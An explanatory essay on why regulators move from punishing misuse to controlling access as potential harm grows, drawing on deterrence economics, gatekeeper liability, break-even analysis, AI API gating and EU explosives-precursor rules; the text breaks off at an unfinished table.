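# Why Regulation Moves from Punishing Users to Controlling Access as Potential Harm Grows

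## Two approaches: punishing misuse and controlling access

Governments have two main ways to keep people from misusing a dangerous good. They can leave it on open sale and punish anyone who does harm with it, or they can require a check before a person gets it. Buyers must now pass these checks to get many firearms, explosive chemicals, pathogens and military technologies, and governments and companies have begun to apply them to artificial intelligence (AI).

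The United States added checks on dangerous pathogens after a 1995 case in which Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio white supremacist, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a Maryland laboratory. The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reported that federal prosecutors could charge him only with fraud because no federal law restricted possession of the germ. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, a law Congress passed in 1996 led to rules, in force from April 1997, for laboratories that send or receive the most dangerous agents.

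### Three moments of intervention

*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) distinguishes three stages at which the law can intervene: before an act, after an act, and after harm occurs.

The state can prevent an act before it happens. Shavell's examples include fencing a reservoir to keep people from polluting it and refusing to let a nuclear power plant operate. This kind of prevention does not depend on fear of a penalty, so a fence works equally well on people who expect to escape detection.

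"Punishment after the act" covers two kinds of sanction. An act-based sanction punishes someone for doing something dangerous, even if no harm resulted. For example, a person who shoots at somebody and misses still faces punishment, and a hotel that operates without the required sprinklers faces a fine even if no fire has broken out. A harm-based sanction applies only to someone who has actually caused harm. Examples include damages after a car accident and the extra punishment a murderer receives compared with someone who only attempted murder. Under either sanction, people remain free to act, and the law relies on the threat of a penalty to deter them.

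The approaches overlap when a misuse takes several steps, as most do. Someone who plans a bombing has to buy chemicals, build the device and plant it. A law against unlicensed possession of the chemicals punishes possession in order to prevent the bombing. Shavell makes the same point about guns: when police disarm a person who has been brandishing a gun, they respond to one act and prevent another. A required check on buyers of a restricted chemical is a barrier to the customer before any misuse, and a shopkeeper who skips the check may face a fine, which is an act-based sanction. Most regimes that control access combine prevention aimed at buyers with penalties aimed at sellers.

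Governments can usually intervene at more than one stage. Shavell observes that fire safety depends both on rules about sprinklers and exits and on lawsuits after a fire, because each covers conduct that the other misses. When legislators introduce a check on buyers, they normally keep the penalties for misuse, so the practical question is what the check adds to those penalties.

### Access controls and gatekeepers

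Shavell mentions both a fence, which keeps everybody out, and a tollgate at the mouth of a tunnel, which stops only oversize vehicles and those with hazardous loads. The tollgate is closer to what regulators want for goods that have many honest uses. An access control is a check that a person must pass before obtaining or using something dangerous. It can take place well before a purchase, as when the police vet an applicant for a firearms licence, or long afterwards, each time the person uses the item. A point-of-sale control is an access control carried out by the seller at the time of purchase.

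Controls at the point of sale depend on gatekeepers, third parties such as sellers or service providers who can prevent misuse by refusing to supply. The term comes from legal scholarship on white-collar crime. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor mainly profit from but could disrupt by refusing to cooperate. The standard cases were accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

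Gatekeepers differ in how much they can see. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, summarises three roles that Kraakman described. A whistleblower alerts the authorities to suspected wrongdoing, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone has a long relationship with a client and can watch and influence what the client does. A hardware shop that sells a bottle of acid to a stranger can act as a bouncer, and perhaps report an odd purchase, but it has no further contact with the buyer after the sale. An accountant who sees a client's books every year is much better placed to notice wrongdoing and influence the client.

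### Four things a check can examine

Checks also differ in what the gatekeeper looks at: the product, the buyer, the content of the order, or the destination or end use.

A check on the product restricts every item on a list of controlled goods, whoever wants it. Such lists often include precursors, which are ordinary chemicals that can also be used to make a dangerous product. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and treats certain chemicals from the last stage of weapons production as weapons themselves.

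A check on the buyer makes the same good available to some people and not to others, depending on their identity, their record or whether they hold a licence. In banking and increasingly elsewhere, this is called know your customer (KYC), which requires suppliers to establish who a customer is and assess the risk of serving them.

When a supplier makes products to specification, it matters to check what each customer has ordered. A DNA synthesis company can use the same machine to make a harmless gene or part of a lethal virus. The product category and the customer's name aren't enough to show whether an order is safe, so the company has to examine the sequence itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists such screening alongside KYC as a defence against biological attacks.

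Export officials rely most on the destination and the end use. An end-use control restricts a good according to what the buyer will do with it. Anderljung and Hazell note that the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 to prevent uses such as domestic surveillance. Buyers in many other countries could still purchase the same chips.

A single transaction can involve all four. Suppose a university laboratory abroad orders a strand of DNA. The supplier may have to establish whether rules cover that type of synthetic DNA, whether the laboratory is genuine, whether the sequence matches a known pathogen, and whether the exporter's government restricts shipments to that country or project. A list of products is easy to apply but doesn't show intentions. A passport or licence identifies the customer but reveals little about this particular order. Screening a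 sequence takes technical skill and a good database. The end use lies in the future, so the supplier has to rely largely on what the customer declares.

### AI models, weights and APIs

An AI model is the part of a computer system that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current general-purpose models are networks of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, and training adjusts those strengths using a very large number of examples. These strengths are called the model's weights. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine the output. The weights are files of numbers that people can copy like any other files, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

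A model is one part of the product that people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Those components can include safeguards, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers.

Developers can make a model available in two main ways. With API gating, they keep the weights on their own servers, and customers' software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests between programs. The developer can check, log or refuse each request. Developers can also publish the weights for download, and anyone can then run these open weights without the developer's involvement. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer who hosts a model can do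 after release, including monitoring use, revoking access and updating safeguards. They observe that the developer loses all of these powers over a copy once someone has downloaded it.

All four kinds of check have counterparts in AI. The product is the model, and a regulator could set the rules according to how capable it is. The buyer is the account holder. The content of the order is the user's request and the model's answer, and the end use is what the user means to do with that answer. Tiered access, which gives users different levels of capability depending on how thoroughly they have been vetted, combines the checks on the product and the buyer. A company that hosts a model has an advantage over the hardware shop because it sees a customer's successive requests, perhaps for months, and so can act more like a chaperone. Anderljung and Hazell suggest using this history to investigate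 or restrict users whose requests look suspicious over time, rather than judging each request alone.

### The claim and its four premises

The claim that regulation moves from punishing users to controlling access as potential harm grows comes in two forms.

The descriptive form of the claim is that regulators moved from punishing misuse to controlling access because the danger grew. Anderljung and Hazell describe the starting point: law enforcement mostly finds and punishes crimes and seldom pre-empts them, though they cite chemical and biological weapons among many exceptions. To establish the claim, a historian has to show both that regulation shifted and that growing danger caused the shift. Plague was no deadlier in 1996 than two years earlier, but legislators had learned how easily a private person could order it. Evidence is needed to decide whether that counts as growing danger or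 as a reaction to one alarming incident.

The normative form is that regulators *should* move from punishing users to controlling access as potential harm grows. Toh and Jain recently argued that access to AI systems should become narrower and more conditional as the systems' capability, autonomy and potential for serious harm increase. Either form could be true without the other, because governments might have tightened access for poor reasons or failed to tighten it when there were good reasons to.

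The normative argument rests on four premises:

1. Above some level of possible harm, punishment after the act is inadequate by itself.
2. The supply passes through parties who can refuse, and someone whom they refuse will find substitutes hard to get.
3. Those parties can tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones well enough.
4. The harm that the checks prevent outweighs the burden on legitimate users.

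If punishment already deters enough misuse, access checks prevent little additional harm. If substitutes are easy to find, would-be misusers may simply switch to another supplier, product or method, which is called displacement. If gatekeepers judge badly, they let dangerous customers through or turn away legitimate users or requests (false refusals). Even a check that works may impose burdens that outweigh its benefits.

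Kraakman's earlier conditions for making gatekeepers liable, which Zittrain quotes, closely resemble the four premises. They require serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter, gatekeepers who can reliably prevent it whatever alternatives the market offers wrongdoers, and a reasonable cost of detection. Kraakman also weighed the burdens on innocent third parties. A further condition, that gatekeepers lack sufficient private reasons to act, has no counterpart among the four premises. It affects whether a check needs to be compulsory. If sellers already turn away dangerous customers to protect their reputations, a legal duty might add little even when all four premises hold.

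Greater potential harm directly supports the premises that punishment is inadequate and that the harm outweighs the burden of controlling access. It does not directly affect the other two premises, which concern how many suppliers there are and how well they can recognise a dangerous request. For example, a pathogen may be far deadlier than a pesticide but no easier to spot in an order.

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to put the last two premises into numbers, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They multiply two ratios:

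- Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses that the check catches ÷ share of legitimate uses that it catches) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

If the product is above 1, the check removes more harm than value, leaving aside the cost of running it. In an invented example, a million people a year buy a chemical, and ten of them intend harm. Sellers refuse eight of those ten, along with 1 percent of the honest customers, or about 10,000 people. If every refusal is final, the check is worthwhile only when the average misuse does more than 1,250 times as much harm as the average honest purchase does good. If refused honest customers can buy a milder chemical and lose only a tenth of the value, the threshold falls to 125. If half of the refused misusers find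 another source, the threshold doubles.

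## Why punishment alone becomes inadequate as possible harm grows

Whether punishment is enough depends on how it deters people. The standard account comes from economics. Jeremy Bentham set out much of it in 1789, and Gary Becker revived the subject with an influential article in 1968.

### Deterrence as an expected penalty

*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) describes a person who weighs the gain from a harmful act against the expected penalty, meaning the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. If the police catch one offender in four and the fine is $4,000, the expected penalty is $1,000, so the person commits the act only if they would gain more than that. This assumes that people treat a risky penalty as equal to its average. A smaller expected penalty is enough to deter people who dislike risk.

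To make offenders take full account of the harm they do, a court should set the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. Here the act does $1,000 of harm and the chance of detection is 25 percent, so the fine is $4,000. Becker's article suggested that governments could get the same deterrence while spending less on policing. If they raised the fine to $10,000 and caught only one offender in ten, the expected penalty would still be $1,000.

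Governments can raise fines to match greater harm, but only up to the offender's wealth. If an act does $1 billion of damage and has the same 25 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to be $4 billion, which almost nobody could pay.

Polinsky and Shavell recommend using the highest possible fines before adding prison, which costs the public much more. Prison terms are also limited, and long ones may deter less than their length suggests. The first years may be the worst because of brutal treatment and stigma, and people give less weight to years far in the future. A 40-year sentence may therefore be much less than twice as frightening as a 20-year one. Huang's University of Chicago dissertation adds the need for "marginal deterrence". If courts gave the maximum sentence for lesser crimes, someone who had already committed one would have no reason not to commit a worse one.

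### Offenders who cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident. For that person, a legal bill of $100,000 is no worse than one of $30,000. People who cannot pay for the harm they cause are judgment-proof, and so are many firms. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility can lose no more than it owns.

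Suppose the plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $5 billion. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the utility's expected penalty is only $100,000. A safety system that removed the risk for $1 million a year would prevent five times its cost in expected harm, but the utility would spend $900,000 a year more on it than it saved in expected penalties.

In Shavell's model, people with very few assets take no care, and care increases with wealth. Under strict liability, people pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were, whereas under a negligence rule, anyone who took proper care owes nothing. Some people who could not pay for the whole harm therefore still find it worth being careful under a negligence rule. For example, a small chemical shop could never pay for the harm from a bombing, but if it were liable only when it had skipped a required check,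 the risk of losing the business might be enough to make it check.

Insurance only partly closes the gap between the harm people can cause and what they can pay. If someone with $30,000 buys insurance against causing a $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium pays for losses the victims would otherwise have borne. Shavell shows that below some level of wealth, even a cautious person will rationally choose not to buy it.

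That model concerns accidents. For deliberate crimes, Shavell's 2003 chapter on the structure of the law gives the example of car thieves, who tend to own little and usually go unpunished. Fines alone would hardly deter them, which helps explain why governments use prison and punish attempts as well as completed crimes.

### Reasons to act earlier or later

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations in choosing between liability after an accident and safety rules before it: who knows more about the danger, whether the people responsible can pay, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run. Shavell's 2003 chapter applies much the same list to the law in general.

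Officials who know little about a risk often do better to wait for evidence of danger before they act. If they don't know how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire, they will struggle to set the right penalty for leaving it there, whereas an injury is evidence that it was dangerous. Similarly, if they cannot tell which gun owners will threaten people, it may be better to punish those who brandish a gun than to stop everyone from carrying one. The case for acting early is stronger when officials know more than the public does. If only the government knows that an insecticide causes cancer, users have no reason to fear a penalty for the harm, so the government may do better to ban it. If a warning would reach users, the government could warn them instead.

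The case for acting before harm occurs is stronger when offenders are hard to find or unable to pay for the damage. It is hard to catch someone who pollutes a reservoir, and hard to trace a cancer to a radiation leak many years before. A fire in a cinema could cause far more deaths than the owner could ever pay compensation for.

Administrative costs sometimes favour prevention and sometimes favour punishment. Fencing a reservoir costs less than surrounding it with police officers, but putting an officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be absurd. Penalising only behaviour that causes harm saves money because most dangerous behaviour hurts nobody. Shavell guesses that courts would have at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge all the behaviour that might cause an accident.

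He uses a numerical example to show how early intervention helps with people who cannot pay. An act is worth 50 to the person who does it and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm of 100 exceeds the benefit, so the act is undesirable. Under a harm-based penalty, the person pays only if the harm occurs. The expected penalty is then 10 percent of whatever they can pay, and it matches the benefit of 50 only if they have assets of at least 500. Under an act-based penalty, the state fines the person 100 whether or not harm follows, so anyone with assets of at least 50 would lose at least as much as they gain from the act.

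This tenfold advantage depends on the act-based penalty being certain. If inspectors catch only half of the people who do the act, the assets needed for deterrence double to 100. If they catch one in ten, the figure rises to 500 and the advantage disappears. Many dangerous acts, such as mixing chemicals at home, are hard to see before they cause harm. An act-based penalty may be less useful against people who do these things than against shops that sell the ingredients without a check, because inspectors can visit shops.

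### What changes when the possible harm is greater

People who argue for access controls often conflate three ideas about great harm that have different implications: penalties can only be so severe, each failure of deterrence does more damage, and some attackers expect to die or escape.

The ceiling on penalties is mainly a problem with careless people and firms. Once the possible harm exceeds everything they own, their expected penalty stops rising with the harm, so they have no reason to take the extra precautions a greater danger calls for. With deliberate offenders, the ceiling matters only if their expected gain exceeds the highest expected penalty. Even a short prison sentence may deter a thief who hopes to make $5,000.

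Greater harm does not by itself make a person harder to deter, because an offender weighs the expected penalty against their own gain, not the victims' losses. A blackmailer who threatens to poison a town's water has the same reasons to hold back whether the town has 1,000 people or 100,000, if the ransom, the chance of arrest and the sentence are the same. In practice, the police would probably try harder to protect the larger town, which would strengthen deterrence. The exception is a person who wants to cause harm for its own sake. A terrorist may see more deaths as a larger gain, and then the limit on penalties becomes a bigger problem as weapons get deadlier.

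As possible harm grows, each failure of deterrence does more damage, even if deterrence works as well as before. Suppose the threat of prison stops 990 of 1,000 would-be offenders. If each of the other ten does $10,000 of damage, the total is $100,000, which a government might tolerate. If each does $10 million, the total is $100 million. This is the best reason to think that punishment alone becomes inadequate for deliberate misuse. It holds as long as deterrence is imperfect, even if dangerous people are not unusually reckless.

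The threat of punishment may not deter attackers who expect to die or escape, however much harm they could do. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan observe that scholars had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" interchangeably, and propose to distinguish people who escape from people who cannot pay. A state can threaten to imprison someone who has no money, and it can improve its detective work against someone who hopes to remain anonymous. Neither would do much to deter suicide bombers, so governments would have a reason to keep explosives from them even if each bomb did only moderate damage.

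### A break-even rule for checks

The argument from the cost of failure makes it possible to estimate when a check on buyers is worth having. Most buyers are honest, and the check does nothing useful in their case. It prevents harm only when a buyer is malicious, the existing penalties have not deterred that buyer, and the check stops them. Multiplying those shares by the harm of a misuse gives the harm that the check prevents per buyer. The check pays for itself when

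(share of malicious buyers) × (share undeterred) × (share the check stops) × (harm per misuse) > cost per buyer.

The cost includes running the check and turning away honest people. Dividing that cost by the three shares gives the break-even harm, and the check is worthwhile when the possible harm exceeds it.

Suppose a chemical has a million buyers, one of whom is malicious. The threat of prison has a 50 percent chance of deterring that buyer. If it fails, a check on buyers has a 40 percent chance of stopping the purchase without the buyer finding a substitute, so the check prevents 0.2 misuses on average. The check costs $1 per buyer to run. It also wrongly refuses 1 percent of honest customers, each of whom loses something worth $100, which adds another $1 per buyer. The total cost is $2 million, so the check is worthwhile if each misuse would do more than $10 million of harm.

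The threshold moves as follows when one input changes and the others stay the same:

| Input | Starting value | Changed value | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious buyers | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | $1 million |
| Malicious buyers | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | $100 million |
| Share undeterred | 50% | 10% | $50 million |
| Share undeterred | 50% | 100% | $5 million |
| Share the check stops | 40% | 10% | $40 million |
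| Share the check stops | 40% | 80% | $5 million |
| Cost per buyer | $2 | $0.20 | $1 million |
| Cost per buyer | $2 | $20 | $100 million |

A bomb that killed several people could easily cause more than $10 million in harm, by the values governments usually place on a life, while a typical theft or fraud would cause far less. The same check could therefore be worthwhile for an explosive ingredient but wasteful for spray paint.

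False refusals can raise the threshold substantially. If the check refused 5 percent of honest customers instead of 1 percent, the cost per buyer would rise to $6 and the threshold to $30 million. Displacement also raises the threshold, because it reduces the share of misusers the check actually stops.

If other factors stay the same, a check that stops at least one malicious buyer becomes justified once the potential harm is large enough. This is the basic reason for tightening access as potential harm grows. But the number of would-be misusers may fall as potential harm grows, because very few people want to cause mass death and fewer still have the skill. If one product could do ten times as much harm as another but attracts a tenth as many would-be misusers, the case for a check is no stronger.

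Governments use a version of this calculation, called break-even analysis, when they cannot estimate the benefits of a rule. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) describes it as a way to work out how large the benefits would have to be to justify the cost. The US Department of Homeland Security used it in the Federal Register's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011), a proposed rule on a fertiliser that can also be used in bombs. Officials took the cost of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and calculated how often the programme would have to prevent a similar attack to offset its own cost. For the invented chemical above, a check that costs $2 million a year would break even if it prevented one $1 billion attack every 500 years.

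Break-even analysis shows how much harm a rule must prevent to justify its cost, but somebody still has to judge whether the rule will prevent that much. The National Academies point out that terrorist attacks in the United States are too rare and too varied to give reliable data. Attackers who cannot get chemicals may also use a vehicle, a gun or a knife instead, or go to another place. Break-even analysis also ignores who bears the cost. An average of $2 per buyer may be trivial, but most of the total might fall on a few farmers or students whom sellers repeatedly refuse.

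### Anderljung and Hazell's conditions for restricting capabilities

Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse-Use Tradeoff is close to the break-even rule but leaves out the cost of running a check. In the example of the invented chemical, false refusals cost $1 per buyer, so if every refusal is final, the tradeoff becomes favourable at $5 million of harm per misuse. Adding the $1 for running the check raises the threshold to $10 million.

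The 2023 paper defines the Targetedness Ratio inconsistently, which could confuse anyone who tries to apply it. The verbal definition divides the percentage decrease in the value of use by the percentage decrease in the harm from misuse, while the formula does the reverse. For a check that prevents 40 percent of the harm and destroys 1 percent of the value, the formula gives 40 and the verbal definition gives 0.025. The formula must be the correct one, because the paper treats a higher ratio as a stronger case for intervening. Multiplying by the verbal version would favor restrictions that do more harm to honest users.

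Anderljung and Hazell consider effects on society as well as on the user. If AI companies denied academics access to their best models for fear of misuse, the public would lose the academics' research and their independent scrutiny of those models. Preventing misuse can also have wider benefits. They cite an estimate that people would receive 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it, which would make email much less useful.

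Anderljung and Hazell concede that restrictions on capabilities are often blunt. A capability is several steps away from any harm, so whoever restricts it knows little about what a particular user will do. Someone who asks an AI model how to hack a network may be a criminal or may be testing the network's security for its owner. The police and courts act later and can look at what the person did. Anderljung and Hazell therefore say that one might generally prefer to limit the damage or respond afterwards, but they say restrictions on capabilities become more attractive under three conditions.

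One reason to control access is that later measures are not effective enough. There is little defence against a nuclear weapon once somebody has launched it, and the threat of retaliation carries its own dangers, so governments try to stop the weapons from spreading.

Another condition is that the harm is large enough. If a product does more harm than good overall, as with an app designed to undress people in photographs, a blunt restriction is acceptable because little of value is lost. If the product is valuable but its rare misuses would be catastrophic, as with drug-design software, the size of the harm justifies spending more on a precise restriction.

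The remaining condition is that the restriction has little effect on legitimate use. Some measures at this stage do not restrict users but make later enforcement easier, for example by making AI-generated text traceable to the person who requested it.

Two of Anderljung and Hazell's cases show how the conditions work together. In 2021 two researchers altered a drug-discovery program called MegaSyn to favour toxic molecules. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 molecules and predicted that some were deadlier than known nerve agents. A chemical attack could happen almost anywhere, and punishment would come too late for the victims. A developer could host such a program on its own servers and block the most toxic results for everyone except approved researchers who need them. However, the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, and Anderljung and Hazell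 think that controls on making the chemicals probably matter more.

The other case is spear phishing, in which criminals send messages tailored to trick a particular person. A fraudulent email can look much like ordinary marketing, so a filter strict enough to stop it would block many honest users. For spear phishing, the paper puts more weight on logging suspicious requests, investigating repeat users, and better defences for recipients.

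In a 2025 journal version, Anderljung and Hazell, joined by Moritz von Knebel, keep the three conditions but say more cautiously that these warrant restrictions "in some circumstances". They also give the screening of DNA orders as an example of a control outside AI.

Whether later measures are effective enough can change over time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that societies usually adapt to the risks of new technologies, and cite long-term falls in smoking and in collisions between cars and pedestrians. Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that restricting the most advanced models cannot solve the underlying problem, because similar capabilities will spread anyway, but that the delay gives society time to build defences. Under the break-even rule, a check that was worthwhile at first may stop being so as these defences reduce the harm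 per misuse. If the danger grows faster than the defences, the case for the check remains.

### When to enlist sellers and other gatekeepers

A government that wants to control access usually needs help from whoever supplies the good. Huang explains that this help is attractive because it is a cheap way to deter offenses. Penalties can only be so severe, so the state has to catch more offenders to deter more of them, and detective work is expensive. A bank or an auditor already sees what its customers are doing and can refuse to serve them.

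Kraakman's four conditions for making gatekeepers liable limit this. Three of them correspond to inputs in the break-even rule: whether penalties leave serious misconduct undeterred, whether gatekeepers can reliably stop it, and how much detection costs. Accounts of the remaining condition conflict. Zittrain quotes it as requiring that gatekeepers' private incentives be missing or inadequate, while Huang summarizes it as requiring that gatekeepers already have incentives. Both versions have some merit, because a supplier that already screens its customers carefully may not need a law, but one that doesn't care about its reputation will do as little as it can get away with.

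Punishment and gatekeeping can also work against each other. Becker proposed saving money by imposing harsher penalties and catching fewer offenders. Huang shows that this can weaken a gatekeeper's motive to block misconduct. An auditor who let a fraudulent client through is likely to face a penalty only if the authorities catch the client, so careless auditors have less to fear when the authorities catch fewer offenders. The effect on gatekeepers whose duty is to *report* misconduct, such as banks, is unclear, because harsher sentences also make each report a stronger deterrent.

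Competition can also lead all banks to check more than is worthwhile. When one bank tightens its checks, money launderers move to its rivals, which then tighten theirs. Huang cites banks that left Caribbean countries to avoid the risk. These responses mostly hurt people who already struggle to get an account.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, a 2017 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that a duty on gatekeepers is justified only if, combined with direct liability for wrongdoers, it deters misconduct more cheaply than other arrangements would. This depends on many conditions that are hard to establish, and the post expresses doubt that governments can often prove it. But the post is about corporate fraud, where the wrongdoer is often a company with money and a fixed address. Direct liability alone looks much weaker against an anonymous bomber.

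### The objection that the state knows too little

The main objection to acting early is that officials often cannot tell which people or activities are dangerous. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models this problem. People can spend money on care to make an accident less likely, and each person knows how much harm they might do. The regulator knows only how possible harm varies across the group, not how much harm each person might do, so it has to set one standard for everybody.

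The ideal amount of spending on care, x, minimises x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm it would cause. If a standard of care is the only tool, a regulator who cannot observe h for each firm uses the average instead. Suppose half of a group of firms could each do $100,000 of harm and the other half $900,000. The regulator sets the standard for a firm that could do $500,000. The less dangerous firms then spend too much on precautions, and the more dangerous ones spend too little.

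Liability avoids this mistake because each firm acts on what it knows about itself, but a firm may never be sued or may lack the assets to pay for the full harm. A firm with assets of y and a chance q of facing a lawsuit minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. Once h exceeds y, further increases in harm don't change the firm's behaviour.

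Shavell finds that using both liability and regulation is usually best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the minimum. Regulation alone is best only when firms are so unlikely to be sued, or have so little to lose, that liability adds nothing. Liability alone is enough when every firm is certain to be sued and can pay in full.

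Applying this model to deliberate misuse takes some care, because a malicious buyer isn't trying to choose the right level of precaution and the state can rarely observe intentions. The objection is therefore stronger for checks on buyers than for safety rules in factories. Still, the model suggests that governments should not rely on checks alone. If penalties already deter most people, a light check that imposes little on honest customers may be better than a strict one.

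Shavell's 2003 chapter suggests coping with limited knowledge in another way, by regulating only what officials can judge with some confidence. Fire codes require sprinklers in hotels but usually don't limit how much wood a hotel may keep in the basement. A comparable approach to dangerous goods would restrict the few products that are very dangerous and have little ordinary use, and leave the rest on open sale. Shavell thinks existing law often regulates too much. He would replace some regulation with fines or taxes based on harm, which don't require officials to work out how everyone ought to behave. But such fines work only if the authorities can find offenders and the offenders can pay.

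### Punishing preparation and possession

A government can punish people for preparing a crime or possessing something dangerous, which lets it act before harm occurs without checking every buyer. Shavell mentions laws against attempts and against carrying certain concealed weapons. These act-based sanctions don't delay purchases. Courts also tend not to punish conduct with little expected harm, such as carrying a pocket knife or taking the first steps towards a crime, which reduces the risk of punishing people who would never have committed the crime.

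A law of this kind would have let prosecutors charge Larry Wayne Harris with an offence that matched the danger of buying plague bacteria, rather than only with fraud. It might also have discouraged him from ordering the bacteria at all.

Possession laws are simplest when hardly anyone has a good reason to own the item. Laboratories need plague bacteria and farmers need fertiliser, so lawmakers have to decide who may keep them. Licensing those owners creates an access control, and sellers will probably have to ask for the licence. The law could instead punish only possession with criminal intent, which better protects honest owners but requires prosecutors to prove what a suspect was planning.

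These laws can also help stop attackers whom no penalty would deter. A bomber who expects to die in the attack may not care about a prison sentence, but the police can still arrest him beforehand if they learn that he has the chemicals. Their only clue may be a seller's record of the purchase or a report that it seemed odd.

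## Control by product: explosives precursors

Product-based control is the simplest way to control access. A government lists the goods that people may obtain only with a licence, and the goods that anyone may buy but whose sales sellers must monitor. Everything else can be sold without these restrictions. The seller checks the product first, and asks about the buyer only if the product is on the list.

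Explosives precursors are a hard case for this approach. A bomb can do enough harm to justify a fairly expensive check, but almost everyone who buys the ingredients is a farmer, cleaner or other honest customer.

### Why precursors are hard to list

Finished explosives are fairly easy to list, since few people outside mining, demolition and the armed forces have a use for a detonator. Precursors are in fertilisers, cleaning products and solvents, and industry handles them in huge amounts. The National Academies' *Domestic Chemical Supply Chain* (2018), a chapter of their report on improvised explosive devices, notes that a bomb small enough for one person to carry takes many orders of magnitude less of these chemicals than the supply chain contains. A representative of the fertiliser company Yara put one product at 75,000 tonnes a year, and it was among the less common of the chemicals that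 most worried the committee. No government could spot a few missing bags in totals that large, so it has to look at individual sales.

Sales to the public are also the hardest to track. Industry tracks the chemicals through much of the supply chain, but oversight seems to weaken towards the end, according to a summary of the study in Medical Xpress (2017). The data suggested that a terrorist could legally buy enough for a homemade bomb in shops.

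The main European law on explosives precursors, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), gives three criteria in its preamble for deciding how strictly to treat a chemical: the threat it poses, the volume of trade in it, and whether a weaker version would still do its ordinary job while being much less useful for making explosives. A dangerous chemical can therefore be regulated lightly if too many people need it. Acetone is on the list of chemicals that sellers must watch, but anyone may buy it, since requiring a licence would burden the millions of people who use it to remove nail varnish.

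When a weaker version of a chemical exists, lawmakers can set a concentration limit and leave everything below it on open sale. This limit is unusually well targeted in Anderljung and Hazell's sense, because it hinders misusers much more than it hinders honest customers. Someone cleaning a drain may hardly notice the difference. A limit works less well for ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, because many farmers want the strong version. The EU regulation lets them have it if they can show a professional need, so the control depends on a judgment about the buyer.

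### From the 2013 regulation to the 2019 one

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) traces the European rules to a 2008 action plan on the security of explosives. The Commission proposed a regulation in 2010, and the EU adopted it in January 2013 as Regulation 98/2013. It restricted the public's access to certain chemicals but let each country make exceptions, by issuing licences or by having sellers register each purchase.

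These exceptions left different rules in different countries. The preamble to the 2019 regulation says the earlier law had helped to reduce the threat but had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors". Between 2015 and 2019, terrorists used homemade explosives in attacks in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon, according to the European Commission. The earlier law was already in effect during these attacks, so it did not stop every bomber, but nobody can know how many attacks it prevented.

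The 2019 regulation, which has applied since February 2021, ended the registration option. It also ended licences for four chemicals that lawmakers decided the public had no legitimate reason to use at high concentrations. EUbusiness reported that the regulation also restricted two more chemicals and required a criminal background check before anyone receives a licence. It now restricts nine chemicals and requires sellers to monitor another nine.

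### What happens at the point of sale

When a customer asks a shop for sulphuric acid, an ingredient of some drain cleaners, the staff first have to know that the acid is on the restricted list. Suppliers must pass this information down the chain, and the shop must be able to show inspectors that its staff know which products contain listed chemicals and what the rules require.

The staff then check the concentration. Anyone may buy sulphuric acid of up to 15 percent by weight. Between 15 and 40 percent, a private customer needs a licence, and above 40 percent no licence is available. Some countries issue no licences, so private customers there cannot buy the acid above 15 percent. For five of the nine restricted chemicals, including ammonium nitrate, no EU country offers private customers a licence to buy above the limit for unlicensed sale.

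A private customer must apply to a public authority for the licence before going to the shop. The authority considers whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether something weaker would do, how they plan to store it, and whether they have criminal convictions anywhere in the EU. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the purpose is legitimate. A licence lasts at most three years. At each sale, the shop checks the licence and the customer's identity and writes the amount on the licence, so the next seller can see what the customer has already bought.

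A business customer doesn't need a licence, but the shop asks for proof of identity, the company's name, address and registration number, and the intended use, and judges whether that use fits the customer's trade. For example, buying a restricted fertiliser fits a farm's trade but is hard to reconcile with a restaurant's. The shop can skip these questions if it has checked the customer within the past year and the new order is similar to earlier ones. It keeps records for 18 months, and inspectors and police can ask to see them.

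| Product | Private customer | Business customer | Must the seller report a suspicious purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
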